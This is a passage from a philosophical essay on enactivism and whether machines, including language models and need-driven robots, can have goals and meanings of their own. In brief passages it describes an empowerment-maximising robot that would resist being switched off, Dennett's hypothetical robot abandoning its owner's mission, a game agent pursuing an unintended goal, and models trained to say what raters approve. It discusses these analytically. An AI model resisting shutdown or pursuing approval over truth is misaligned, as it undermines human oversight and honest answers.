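Weber and Varela start from our own experience of concern, rather than trying to derive concern from a description that contains none. They point out that people are organisms and know from their own case what it is to want to go on existing. Jonas's slogan for this was "life can only be known by life". When we watch a bacterium swim away from a harmful chemical, we can recognise a struggle to continue because we are in one ourselves.

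Villalobos and Ward's *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science* (2016) calls this inference anthropomorphic because it credits every organism with features of human experience. They argue that it conflicts with the methodological rule in science against assuming unexplained purposes in nature, and that Jonas himself understood his project to depend on an assumption incompatible with it. Several commentaries disagree. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity* replies that Varela's enactivism does try to justify its claims about purpose scientifically. *Modern Anthropomorphism and Phenomenological Method* suggests that some anthropomorphism is compatible with today's life sciences, and *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT* argues that the charge is ambiguous enough to apply to Villalobos and Ward's own position.

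Lived experience is good evidence that things matter to at least some organisms, but it is hard to extend this to the rest. A person has a nervous system, feelings and memories as well as a metabolism, and nobody can tell from their own case alone which of these makes things matter to them. If it is metabolism, Jonas is right that things matter to bacteria. But he is wrong if it is feeling, and a machine could then be alive without anything mattering to it.

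Kee takes a position between the two sides. He defends lived experience as a starting point but reserves sense-making in the strict sense for creatures that feel, and he recommends starting with the animals most like us and working outwards. He observes that Maurice Merleau-Ponty, another philosopher enactivists rely on, discussed only animals with central nervous systems in his book on behaviour.

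A more modest claim is that a drought can be bad for an oak whether or not the oak feels anything. Most people would probably accept this, but not that running short of oxygen is bad for a flame, so self-production seems to affect our judgements about what can be harmed. This gives enactivists a starting point, though it doesn't prove that the judgements are right.

### People who act against survival

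Even if survival makes some things matter, people often care about things that don't help them survive. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023) holds that the primary goal of any organism is to keep itself alive. In a footnote on exceptions, he explains most self-sacrifice by inclusive fitness, the idea that an organism can spread its genes by helping its relatives. He thinks this does not explain human suicide, but adds that overcoming the survival instinct takes considerable effort.

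Inclusive fitness may explain how self-sacrifice evolved, but it doesn't make self-sacrifice a success by the norm of self-maintenance. When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, its barbed sting usually lodges in the skin and the bee dies. The sting protects the colony but fails by the norm of the bee's own continuation. Anyone who calls it a success is using a norm that comes from the colony or from evolutionary history, not from the bee's production of itself. Kinship may not even be involved when a soldier dies to save the rest of a platoon.

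A hunger striker needs food and feels hungry but treats an offer of food as a threat to the protest. An enactivist can fairly point out that the protest has force only because the striker needs food to survive. Survival may therefore still be one source of significance, but the case refutes the idea that things matter to people only to the extent that they help them stay alive.

Suicide is a more direct counterexample, because the person has come to see continued life itself as bad. The effort that Jaeger mentions suggests that a tendency to survive is usually still present, but this tendency evidently doesn't settle what the person values. Enactivists could retreat to a claim about origins, that only a being whose life was once at stake for it could come to reject that life. None of these cases refutes that claim, but it is much weaker than the claim that survival is the standard by which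 everything else is good or bad.

Mathematics is remote from survival in a different way. In 1993 a referee found a gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Wiles spent about a year repairing it. The gap mattered a great deal to him, though it didn't threaten his life. Wiles had to be alive to care about the proof, but he had to be alive to do anything, and the theory is supposed to explain why things matter to an organism.

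### Habits with norms of their own

Some enactivists reply that habits can sustain themselves too, as a living body does. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits could be autonomous identities at a level above the organism. Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, develop this idea. They compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that carves it deeper. The more often someone acts out a habit, the more their nerves, muscles and surroundings come to support it, and the more likely they are to repeat it.

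Barandiaran and Rama say that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. The kind of norms they want require a web of habits that depend on one another, so that an action can strengthen or endanger the web. A mathematician's web might include checking each step, looking for counterexamples and explaining arguments to colleagues. A gap in a published proof disturbs many of these activities at once, which would help explain why it matters so much to the mathematician. Social practices help sustain such webs, since journals, seminars and students give the mathematician reasons to carry on.

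Barandiaran and Rama apply their account to a mistake that infants make between about 8 and 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it there. The experimenter then hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant often searches at A again. If the experimenter moves the infant to the other side of the table after the A trials, so that A and B swap sides for the infant, the infant tends to find the toy at B by searching on the same side as before.

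Barandiaran and Rama conclude that the infant's habit of reaching towards A conflicts with the goal of getting the toy. They locate the error in this failure of coordination, for example between reaching towards A and looking towards B. Infants also look at the people around them more after searching in the wrong place, which suggests that the failure matters to them. The infants' survival is never at stake, so if this account is right, behaviour can go wrong by a norm not directly connected to staying alive.

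However, the norm of a habit is only to continue. By that standard, reaching towards A again is a success, and it counts as a mistake only because the infant also wants the toy. A similar problem arises for mathematics. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found the flaw. Their habits and institutions sustained themselves well in the meantime, even though the proof was invalid. A self-sustaining practice can explain why flaws in proofs matter to mathematicians, but not what makes something a flaw, which depends on the content of the proof.

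The reply works better for the hunger striker, whose political commitments might form a web of habits that conflicts with the body's needs. But if the striker dies, that web ends too. A movement might outlive the striker and benefit from the sacrifice, but then the movement is what sustains itself, and the enactivist still has to explain why its survival is good for the striker. Suicide is even harder to explain, since it may serve neither the body nor any practice the person belongs to.

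### Whether habits let machines in

If a web of habits can have norms of its own, does it need a living body? Barandiaran and Rama exclude ordinary machines. A robot that stops after finishing a task may just have followed its instructions, and the outcome may be a success only to an observer. They count behaviour as goal-directed only if the goal shapes it from the start, the agent can compensate for disturbances and find other routes, and success or failure affects what the agent does afterwards. An agent that fails might try a different method, or give up and turn to something else. Blindly repeating the same action, like a faulty washing machine that keeps running one programme, doesn't meet these requirements.

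Modern software can do much of this. A language model that runs in a loop with tools can notice that a command has failed, try another and eventually abandon the plan. But most deployed models still lack habits in the riverbed sense. Their internal numbers usually stay fixed while people use them, so giving a certain answer today doesn't make the model more likely to give it tomorrow, and a model that nobody runs for a year loses nothing. The requirements don't include a metabolism, and a robot would come closer to meeting them if it kept learning from its own activity and its skills faded unless it used them.

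Barandiaran and Rama say that biological processes support the web of habits and strongly influence it, but they leave aside how norms pass from the living body to behaviour. The answer decides whether a lifeless robot could have norms. If habits get their norms only by serving the body, they can't explain why a hunger striker's cause matters more to the striker than food. But if habits have norms independently of the body, a robot with the right web of habits could have them too. An enactivist might reply that norms need a living body to get started and then become partly independent of it, but that would require an argument that nothing else could start them.

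Jaeger argues that only systems that manufacture themselves can set their own goals, and that only systems with their own goals are agents. In a cell, enzymes and membranes channel chemical reactions so that they produce more enzymes and membranes, so the cell builds the conditions for its own activity. Candle flames and hurricanes also keep going by using up energy, but in Jaeger's view they don't build such conditions. An algorithm runs under conditions supplied by others, including its instructions, its data and the computer. He argues that even a language model that learns without labelled examples is carrying out a task that people chose for it. The enactivists Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke have made a related argument about robots.

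Jaeger accepts that programmers can imitate self-production in software, but argues that the imitation would still lack something because engineers design computers to keep software separate from hardware. A cell's genes contain instructions for the molecules that read them, whereas a program does not build the chip that runs it. This clear difference between cells and today's computers shows that software agents are not autopoietic in the full physical sense.

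It is less clear that a system must build its own parts to have a goal. Jaeger thinks it must, because an organism keeps itself alive and "nobody told it to do so". But a robot could acquire a goal that nobody gave it, for instance through learning, without building any of its hardware. Jaeger would trace such a goal back to the people who designed the learning process. He also argued in 2023 that algorithms can't deal with ambiguity, such as double meanings, but language models now routinely explain puns. So either a system can handle ambiguity without being an agent in his sense, or it can be such an agent without building its own parts.

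## Whether a goal is the agent's own or its designer's

Jaeger's view that a robot's learned goals ultimately come from its designers is close to Menant's third premise, that a machine's constraints and meanings are only derived. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) reach a similar conclusion about robots but say more about what a robot would need for a goal to be its own.

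### Giving a robot hunger and thirst

Froese and Ziemke were responding to "embodied AI", an approach that took off in the late 1980s. Its engineers linked a robot's sensors closely to its motors instead of having the robot reason over an internal model of the world. This creates a loop between sensing and moving, like the swimming bacterium's. Froese and Ziemke think an agent needs such a loop to have a perspective of its own, but that the loop alone isn't enough.

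A thermostat senses and acts in a loop. It turns on the heater, the room warms up, its sensor registers the warmth, and it turns the heater off. The computer scientist Stan Franklin wrote that the overriding concern of any autonomous agent, human or thermostat, is what to do next. Froese and Ziemke reply that the thermostat's agenda comes from its designer, so its "concern" is a metaphor.

An obvious remedy is to give the machine motivations. Guidelines for embodied AI recommended a "value system", a component that rates the robot's actions as good or bad. Domenico Parisi described a robot with two extra inputs meant to encode its hunger and thirst. Froese and Ziemke accept that these inputs influence what the robot does, but not that the robot wants to drink. In their view, the inputs only complicate the route from sensors to motors, and an observer has to interpret them as hunger and thirst.

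A programmer could rename a robot's "thirst" input without changing how the robot behaves, so the label has no effect. But hunger in animals also works partly through signals that change how the animal responds to what it senses. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which makes rats eat more, and nobody concludes from this that the rat's hunger exists only in a physiologist's mind. So the difference between the rat and the robot can't just be that the robot's hunger is a signal.

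Froese and Ziemke distinguish an agent's own goals from its designer's by what happens when the system stops. A target-seeking torpedo, an example they take from Jonas, still exists when its guidance is switched off, whereas an organism ceases to exist when its metabolism stops permanently. They therefore require an artificial agent to generate its own identity and to protect that identity by regulating its behaviour (the adaptivity that Di Paolo added to autopoiesis). They leave open whether this requires a metabolism. They also concede in a footnote that a precarious existence doesn't logically entail a meaningful perspective, and they ask readers to judge the claim by how coherent a theory it allows.

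The thermostat example combines two complaints: somebody else chose the thermostat's goal, and the thermostat loses nothing if the room stays cold. One complaint can apply without the other. If an engineer built a robot that fell apart unless it kept repairing itself, the engineer would have chosen the goal of repair, but the robot would still depend on achieving it.

### Dennett's survival machine

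In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), the philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked the idea that a goal is less real because it came from a designer. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for four centuries. You could install it somewhere safe, but someone might build a motorway there. So you put it inside a giant robot that can look for energy and move away from danger.

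You will be unconscious, so the robot will have to make its own plans. If other people have had the same idea, it will have to compete and cooperate with their robots. It will form subsidiary goals, some of which could take a century. It may even act against your interests, for example if another robot persuades it to give up its mission.

If artefacts have only derived purposes, then all of this robot's purposes are derived from yours. Dennett points out that the biologist Richard Dawkins describes us similarly, as survival machines for our genes. Our bodies are built the way they are because similar bodies helped copies of those genes persist. If the robot's purposes are derived because it is built the way it is to help something else survive, then ours are derived too, from those of our genes. Dennett accepts this conclusion. He thinks our purposes are real even though they are derived,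 and that there is no underived kind for the robot to lack.

In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) complained that philosophers had dismissed the argument even though the biology behind it is uncontroversial, but someone could accept the biology and still object to the comparison.

One objection is that you want to reach 2401, whereas genes don't want anything, so we can't derive our purposes from theirs. Dennett replied that the first purposes must come from a process without purposes, since otherwise every purpose would require an earlier one. Menant could agree and say that this makes evolved purposes the original ones, while the robot's are derived from its designer's.

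However, on this view the robot's purposes are second-hand only because its maker had a mind, and it is hard to see why that should matter so much. Some parents have a child partly so that somebody will take over the farm. If the child grows up wanting to farm, the wish is still the child's own. The view also implies that an identical robot produced by a blind process would have purposes of its own.

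Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, objects that selection doesn't explain our minds the way a designer explains a machine. In his example, his shirt is white partly because he didn't spill coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say its colour is derived from that. So even if selection partly explains our purposes, they may not be derived from it. The philosopher Elliott Sober doubts that selection explains an organism's traits at all. On his view, a cat has sharp teeth because a mutation produced them in an ancestor and the cat inherited them. Selection removed the blunt-toothed rivals, but that doesn't explain why this cat's teeth are sharp.

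Nanay also argues that a designer's intention settles what a corkscrew is for, but the selection of past hearts settles what your heart is for only if your heart is the same type of thing. He can't find a way to sort organs into types without already relying on their functions. Sorting by shape fails because a malformed heart is still a heart, and sorting by shared ancestry fails because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg are versions of the same limb. One could count only recent ancestors, but Nanay thinks that what counts as recent again depends on the function. This seems too pessimistic, since a fixed cut-off, such as the last thousand generations, would identify flying as the wing's function and seeing as the eye's. The shirt example is more damaging to Dennett, although Nanay says that none of this shows that computers can't think.

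An enactivist can accept that origins don't matter and ask what is at stake for the robot now. If you die in the capsule, the robot has failed, but it can carry on as before, because it protects itself only as a means of protecting you. By contrast, a person who never has children has done little to spread their genes and may still have an excellent life, so people evidently have a good of their own, distinct from whatever explains their design. Dennett describes no such good for the robot. His argument does refute the claim that a goal can't be an agent's own if the agent was built to serve something else.

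### Content from a history of selection or learning

Dennett's argument belongs to a wider debate about *teleosemantics*, a family of theories in which a state's content depends on the function it acquired through selection or learning. Unlike Menant's definition, these theories explain what the paramecium's acid sensors are supposed to register. According to Ruth Millikan, the function of a biological device is roughly whatever its ancestors did that helped to get them copied. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping blood is what helped earlier hearts get copied. Similarly, the paramecium has acid sensors because earlier ones steered cells away from acid. If a harmless chemical sets them off, they represent acid where there is none, so the paramecium can make a mistake.

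Teleosemanticists disagree about which part of a signal's history determines what it represents. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. For Millikan, the signal in the frog's brain represents food, because the swallowing and digestion that followed the signal helped past frogs only when the object was food. For Karen Neander, it represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what the detector was selected to respond to. So when the object is a pellet, the signal is false on Millikan's view and true on Neander's.

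Fred Dretske thought that beliefs get their content from learning. Suppose an animal has an internal state that reliably indicates water. If the animal learns to move in a certain way when it is in that state, because the state indicates water, then indicating water becomes the state's function. So Dretske told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original meanings by learning, though it couldn't have them when it was created. Dennett replied that if learning can do this within a lifetime, natural selection can do it over the history of a species. He also endorsed Jerry Fodor's objection that there is no clear point at which learning stops and the meaning becomes fixed.

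Dennett thinks that functions matter but are often indeterminate. He describes a vending machine built to accept US quarters and later moved to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal. If the local drinks company chose the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, it is now correct for the machine to accept them and a mistake to accept US quarters, although nothing inside it has changed. If the machine arrived by accident, he thinks there is no fact about what its first acceptance in Panama means. He would say the same about the frog's signal when the evidence supports more than one reading.

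On any of these theories of natural functions, content depends on the past, either on how earlier devices helped their owners or their genes, or on how learning shaped the state. The agent need not want to survive now, and the function need not benefit the creature that performs it. A honeybee's sting, for example, has the function of defending the colony rather than the bee that uses it. Teleosemantics therefore allows a state to have content that does not matter to the agent.

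Donald Davidson's Swampman (1987) is the best-known problem case. Lightning destroys Davidson's body in a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranges a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that the copy couldn't mean what he meant by the word "house", because it had not learned the word in a setting that would give the word the right meaning. Millikan had already described an accidental double in 1984 and concluded that it would have no beliefs or intentions, because it had the wrong history.

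Many people find this conclusion hard to accept. Whatever Swampman's words mean, acid burns him and he will starve unless he eats. If acid water is bad for Davidson, it is surely bad for his copy too, from the moment the copy exists. Swampman may therefore lack semantic content because he has no history, even though things still have significance for him. This is a problem for anyone who wants a single test for whether all of an agent's meanings are intrinsic.

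### Three tests for owning a goal

Participants in the debate have used origin and self-maintenance to decide whether a goal belongs to an agent. Another possible test is whether the agent can revise the goal. The table applies all three tests to a thermostat, Swampman, a sheepdog and a trained network. The network is based on agents that researchers trained on the video game CoinRun by rewarding them for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and kept running to the right, a goal that nobody had written.

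| System and goal | Where did the goal come from? | Does failure threaten the system? | Can the system revise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: keep the room at 20°C | A designer and a user | No | No |
| Swampman: find food | An accident | Yes | To some extent, since he could fast |
| Sheepdog: round up sheep | Breeding and training | Not directly | To some extent, through learning |
| Game network: run to the right | Training, but nobody intended it | No | Only if training continues |

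The origin of a goal is a poor test of whether the goal is the agent's own. If a thermostat's dial slips to 23°C in the delivery van, nobody has chosen that temperature, but it still isn't the thermostat's own goal. So the fact that nobody wrote the network's goal isn't enough to make it the network's own. Conversely, breeders chose dogs for herding, but when a sheepdog slips out of the yard to chase sheep, the goal it pursues is still its own.

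The self-maintenance test handles the thermostat and Swampman better. But herding keeps the dog alive only because the farmer feeds it, and a good pet home would keep it alive without herding. As with the hunger striker, the test can show that an agent has something at stake, but not which of its other goals are its own.

Revision seems important for commitments such as a career or a political cause. A person who has considered giving up farming and decided against it owns that choice more fully than someone who never thought about it. Basic needs are different, because a newborn baby's hunger is its own even though the baby can't reconsider it. An agent also needs some standard for revising its goals, and if that standard had to be open to revision as well, the process would never get started. Dennett's robot could abandon its owner after talking to another robot, but it might only have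 exchanged one outside influence for another.

Menant's third premise relies on where a goal came from, so it doesn't work as it stands. He could replace it with Froese and Ziemke's claim that today's machines have nothing at stake. That claim is more plausible, but it concerns how machines work now, which a designer could in principle change.

### What training gives a language model

If learning can give states their functions, training a language model might too. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it does. On their account, a state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has a history that gives it the function of doing so. They call this *referential grounding*. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that this is the kind of grounding at issue but thinks the problem is still unsolved.

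The model gets its information through people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can talk about it because we have heard or read about it from others, and some people along that chain have handled it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the model as one more link in the chain. They accept that the model's output gets its meaning through people, but deny that this makes the meaning merely an interpretation by whoever reads it.

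It is harder to show that the model has the right functions. A model can succeed at predicting the next token of a text by repeating a common falsehood. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on later training with human feedback. People rank several answers to the same prompt, partly by whether they are true. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and the developers adjust the model so that this network scores its answers higher. Because the scores depend partly on how the world is, Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the model acquires the function of producing true statements. A false answer then fails by the model's own standard, so the model can misrepresent things.

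They suggest more tentatively that other kinds of learning could have the same effect. Examples in a prompt can set a temporary standard of accuracy, as when a prompt lists the numerical codes for a few colours and the model has to supply the code for another. A network trained on written records of the board game Othello appears to track the state of the board, which may give it a function that concerns the game as well as the notation.

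A body makes little difference on this account. In a project called SayCan, a language model broke requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps, which a real robot carried out. But the robot's success or failure had no effect on the model's training. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that being attached to a robot did nothing to connect the model's words with apples.

The weak point is the step from human rankings to truth. If raters share the common but false belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, they will reward a model for saying so. The model's function might then be to say what raters approve of, and the false answer would be a success. This is the problem of the frog again, since approval and truth usually go together in training, as small dark moving things and food do in a pond. The problem is less serious where developers train a model on mathematics or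 programming problems and software checks the answers, because raters' beliefs then matter much less.

The designers' role doesn't obviously undermine the proposal. Training a model is more like training a dog than building a fuel gauge, where somebody decides what the needle should indicate. Developers choose what to reward, but they don't assign functions to particular internal states of a model, and they often have to run experiments to find out what those states track.

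Even if the proposal is right, it explains only semantic content. A model that gives a false answer fails to perform a function, but nothing in Coelho Mollo and Millière's account implies that the model is worse off.

### Keeping options open

Other researchers have tried to supply what Froese and Ziemke said was missing. In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge propose a value that doesn't refer to any task chosen by a designer. *Empowerment* measures how much an agent could affect what it will sense next:

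$$E(s_t) = \max_{p(a_t)} I(S_{t+1}; A_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's current state, $A_t$ is its action and $S_{t+1}$ is what it senses afterwards. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing the action helps predict the next sensor reading. The formula takes the highest value of $I$ over all ways of choosing actions, so it measures the agent's options, whether or not the agent uses them.

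Suppose a robot on a grid can move in four directions and can sense which square it is on. In the open, its four moves lead to four different squares, so its empowerment is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so there are only three possible results and its empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. If someone switches it off, its empowerment is zero. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore avoid corners and resist being switched off, although nobody had told it to do either.

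Guckelsberger and Salge treat zero empowerment as the boundary of the agent's viability, because an agent that can't affect what it senses can't do anything to recover. They consider this a better measure than battery charge, since a robot with a full battery can still be switched off. Empowerment can also show how much better or worse one situation is than another, as Di Paolo wanted. On a narrow bridge in a strong wind, a robot near the edge is more likely to be blown off and lose its ability to act, so the middle is better even if the robot is undamaged in both places.

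Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge that maximising empowerment doesn't make an agent's existence precarious, and can only help to maintain an existence that is already precarious for some other reason. They also note that the formula assumes a boundary between agent and world, whereas an autopoietic system has to produce its own. They admit that empowerment isn't truly emergent either, but consider it "sufficiently intrinsic" because an agent can calculate it from its own sensors and actions, whatever its body or task.

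But a goal can be independent of any task without belonging to the agent. A designer who installs this formula has chosen what the robot will pursue, and the same formula would suit any other robot equally well. Things can also matter to an agent that has zero empowerment. Surgical patients occasionally wake up during an operation while a drug keeps every muscle paralysed. While paralysed, they can do nothing to change what they sense, but the pain matters to them enormously. People also give up options for things they value, as when they take monastic vows.

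### Free energy and habits

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, ask how engineers could build agents that are the source of their own values and goals. They think machines that physically produce themselves have proved difficult to build, so they turn to Di Paolo's suggested alternative of self-sustaining habits. They propose to model these habits with the *free energy principle*, a mathematical framework developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

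The principle starts from the fact that an organism can survive in only a small range of conditions. A fish is usually in water, and a person's blood oxygen is usually within certain limits. Conditions outside this range are improbable for that kind of organism, and the theory calls them surprising, whether or not the organism notices anything. An organism can't calculate directly how surprising its situation is. But it can keep down a related quantity called free energy, $F$, which is never lower than the surprise:

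$$F \geq -\ln p(s)$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of the sensory state $s$ for a system of that kind. An organism can reduce $F$ by adjusting its internal states to fit its surroundings, or by acting to bring about the states it expects. Eating before blood sugar falls too low is an example of acting in this way.

If minimising free energy were enough to give a system goals of its own, too many things would have them. Kiverstein and colleagues themselves point out that two pendulums hanging from the same beam can also be described as minimising free energy. Each affects the other through the beam until they swing in step, and each can be described as inferring the other's motion. The free-energy description also fits the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine much as a thermostat regulates temperature.

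They therefore distinguish this "mere" active inference from an adaptive kind, in which a system compares possible actions by the free energy it expects from each. Their example of the adaptive kind is a simulated bacterium that learned to swim towards food. This distinction excludes the pendulums, but a designer could program a robot to look ahead in the same way, so looking ahead does not show that the robot's goals are its own.

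Kiverstein and colleagues also discuss whether the mathematics of the free energy principle suits living agents. Some critics say that a system which keeps returning to the same steady state retains no trace of its history, whereas organisms change permanently as they develop and learn. Others argue that the equations apply only when system and environment influence each other symmetrically, but an agent is supposed to regulate that relation from its own side. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that a system can keep moving between temporary patterns without settling into any of them, which would let its history shape what it does next. They acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has built the formal models needed to show this. They also say that the free energy principle needs enactivism to solve the problem of meaning, so they don't expect the equations to explain on their own why anything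 matters to the system.

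## Experiments with machines that have artificial needs

Kiverstein and colleagues were still looking for mathematics that could describe an agent with values of its own. Other researchers have started more simply, by giving a program or robot a number that stands for energy, thirst or health and letting it learn to keep that number in a good range. Froese and Ziemke's complaint about Parisi's hungry robot applies to all of these machines, because a designer chose the number. But experimenters can add, change or remove an artificial need and see which of a machine's abilities depend on it.

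### Turning a need into a reward

Most of these machines use *reinforcement learning*. An agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. The designer usually decides directly what earns a reward, such as scoring points in a game. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) instead calculate the reward from the state of the agent's body. They wanted to explain how needs shape learning in animals, but engineers can use the same method in machines.

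In their model, the state of the body at time $t$ is a list of numbers, $H_t = (h_{1,t}, \ldots, h_{N,t})$, for things like blood glucose and temperature. Each has an ideal value, the *set point* $h_i^*$. The *drive* measures how far the body is from its set points:

$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|h_i^* - h_{i,t}\right|^n}$$

The parameters $m$ and $n$ control how steeply the drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. If an outcome such as a meal changes the body by $K_t$, the reward is the resulting fall in the drive:

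$$r(H_t, K_t) = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

Suppose a robot has a single need, energy, with a set point of 100 and a drive of $(100 - \text{energy})^2$ (the formula above with $n = 4$ and $m = 2$). At energy 40, the drive is $60^2$, or 3,600. Ten units of food raise the energy to 50 and cut the drive to 2,500, so the food is worth 1,100. At energy 90, the same ten units cut the drive from 100 to 0 and are worth 100. At energy 100, they push the robot past its set point and are worth −100.

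A second need changes these values. If the robot at energy 40 is also 60 units short of water, the same ten units of food are worth about 708 instead of 1,100, with $m$ and $n$ unchanged. Keramati and Gutkin use this effect to explain why one urgent need makes animals less interested in others, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

Menant said that a meaning is a connection between information and a constraint, and this model quantifies that connection. The model describes significance, or at least the part that shows up in behaviour. The food's value to the robot varies with the robot's condition, even though its chemical composition stays the same.

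Things that don't affect the body directly can acquire this kind of value too. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. The alcohol lowered their temperature on the first day, but the drop disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals had apparently learned to warm themselves when they noticed the cue. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent could respond to the cue by warming itself or doing nothing, and it also learned to warm itself.

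The model also allows for mistakes, which were a problem for Menant's definition. An animal can't wait for digestion to learn whether a food was worth eating, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that it estimates the benefit from taste and smell. The reward depends on this estimate, but the food's actual effect on the body can differ. Saccharin tastes sweet but contains no usable energy, so an animal that seeks it out has overestimated its benefit. In another experiment they discuss, thirsty animals learned to work for water delivered to the mouth, but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach, where they couldn't taste it.

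An estimate that can be too high or too low has something like semantic content, but not much. It concerns only what a substance will do for the body, so two foods with the same taste and the same effects would get the same estimate even if one was fruit and the other meat.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close to the set points as it can, if it gives less weight to later rewards. Without this discounting, the total reward depends only on where a path starts and ends. A robot that goes from energy 40 to energy 90 collects 3,500 in total whether it climbs steadily or first lets its energy drop to 5. The formula also doesn't represent death. At energy 0 the drive is 10,000, which is a bad score, but the robot keeps working unless the designer adds a rule that stops it.

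A robot with a job has to balance its needs against its task. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews ways of doing this, including the formula

$$r_t = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda c_H$$

where $c_H$ is a penalty for being outside the safe internal range and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at the task from making up for serious internal damage, as survival overrides other opportunities in animals. But subtracting a penalty doesn't guarantee that. If delivering a parcel earns 60 points and draining the battery costs 50, the robot does best by delivering the parcel and draining its battery. The designer can raise $\lambda$, but then the designer has decided how much the robot's survival is worth. Candia-Rivera makes no larger claim for these systems, and uses "meaning" only for engineered relevance, adding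 that artificial systems have no "existential concern or lived significance".

### A network that depends on what it classifies

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed a class of vulnerable robots that would regulate their internal condition as organisms do, so that the machines would have more at stake than a score. They looked to soft robotics, which uses flexible materials, for ways to build them. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, quotes the question behind the proposal, "Whose goals?" Man and Damasio doubted that an agent deserves to be called intelligent if it follows orders so narrowly that it endangers itself. Sims gives the example of a machine that recognises threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being damaged by one.

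They predicted that machines with something like homeostasis could have something like feelings, which would motivate the machines and help them evaluate their actions. They also predicted that such machines would adapt better to a changing world. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested the second prediction with a computer program rather than a soft robot.

Man and colleagues criticize earlier work in which designers programmed systems to keep certain numbers in a set range and called those numbers "homeostatic", though they had no necessary effect on how well the system worked. They chose a number that does affect performance, the network's *learning rate*, which controls how much the network changes after each example. A network with a high rate picks up new patterns quickly but also loses old ones quickly.

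The network had to identify handwritten digits, and it worked as follows:

1. The network looks at an image and guesses which digit it shows.
2. At regular intervals, for instance every hundred images, it can "ingest" the digit. Digits from 0 to 4 lower the learning rate by a small step, and digits from 5 to 9 raise it.
3. Before deciding, the network runs two simulations of itself on recent examples, one with the present learning rate and one with the changed rate.
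4. If the changed rate gives more accurate answers, the network ingests the digit. Otherwise it rejects it.

The researchers kept swapping labels to make the world unstable. One swap labeled every image of a 0 "nine" and every image of a 9 "zero", so the network had to unlearn what it had learned. They compared the needy network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate drifted at random, running each version 20 times.

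When the labels stayed the same, and with up to about 10 label swaps per pass through the data, the network with a constant learning rate was the most accurate and the needy network was only slightly worse. At 500 swaps per pass, or roughly one every hundred images, the constant-rate network fell almost to the level of guessing, while the needy network kept improving. The needy network was also the most accurate on average when calm and unstable periods alternated. However, it raised its learning rate in unstable periods and hardly lowered it afterwards, which hurt its accuracy in later calm periods. The results were similar with pictures of clothing.

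Man and colleagues attribute the advantage to vulnerability, since a network that misidentifies a digit may mispredict what the digit will do to it. But in their published pseudocode, the effect of a digit depends on the network's guess, not the true digit. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, its learning rate changes as it would for an 8. The guess only determines whether the network tries a higher or lower rate, so a mistake can't harm it in the way that mistaking a death cap for an edible mushroom harms a person.

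The testing in step 3 could easily account for most of the benefit. A network that tried random changes to its learning rate, and kept those that improved its accuracy, might do just as well without any digits being good or bad for it. The version with the wandering rate doesn't rule this out, because its rate did not respond to how fast the labels were changing. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with Adam, a standard way to adjust the size of a network's learning steps automatically.

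The experiment was meant to give digits significance for a network by making them affect how well it learns, but this does little to give them semantic content. The network learns to call a certain shape "nine" because that shape is labeled "nine" in the data, and when the researchers swap the labels, it learns to call a different shape "nine". Its need affects how fast it learns the labels, but not which label goes with which shape.

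### Robots that learn words for their needs

Roboticists have also tried to connect needs with words. *Robot device and behavior control method for robot device* (Fujita, 2004) is a patent for a robot that learns about an object partly by storing how the object changes the robot's internal state. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes earlier work in which Fujita and colleagues linked the names of objects to predicted changes in the robot's internal state, so that a name carried information about whether the object would help the robot survive.

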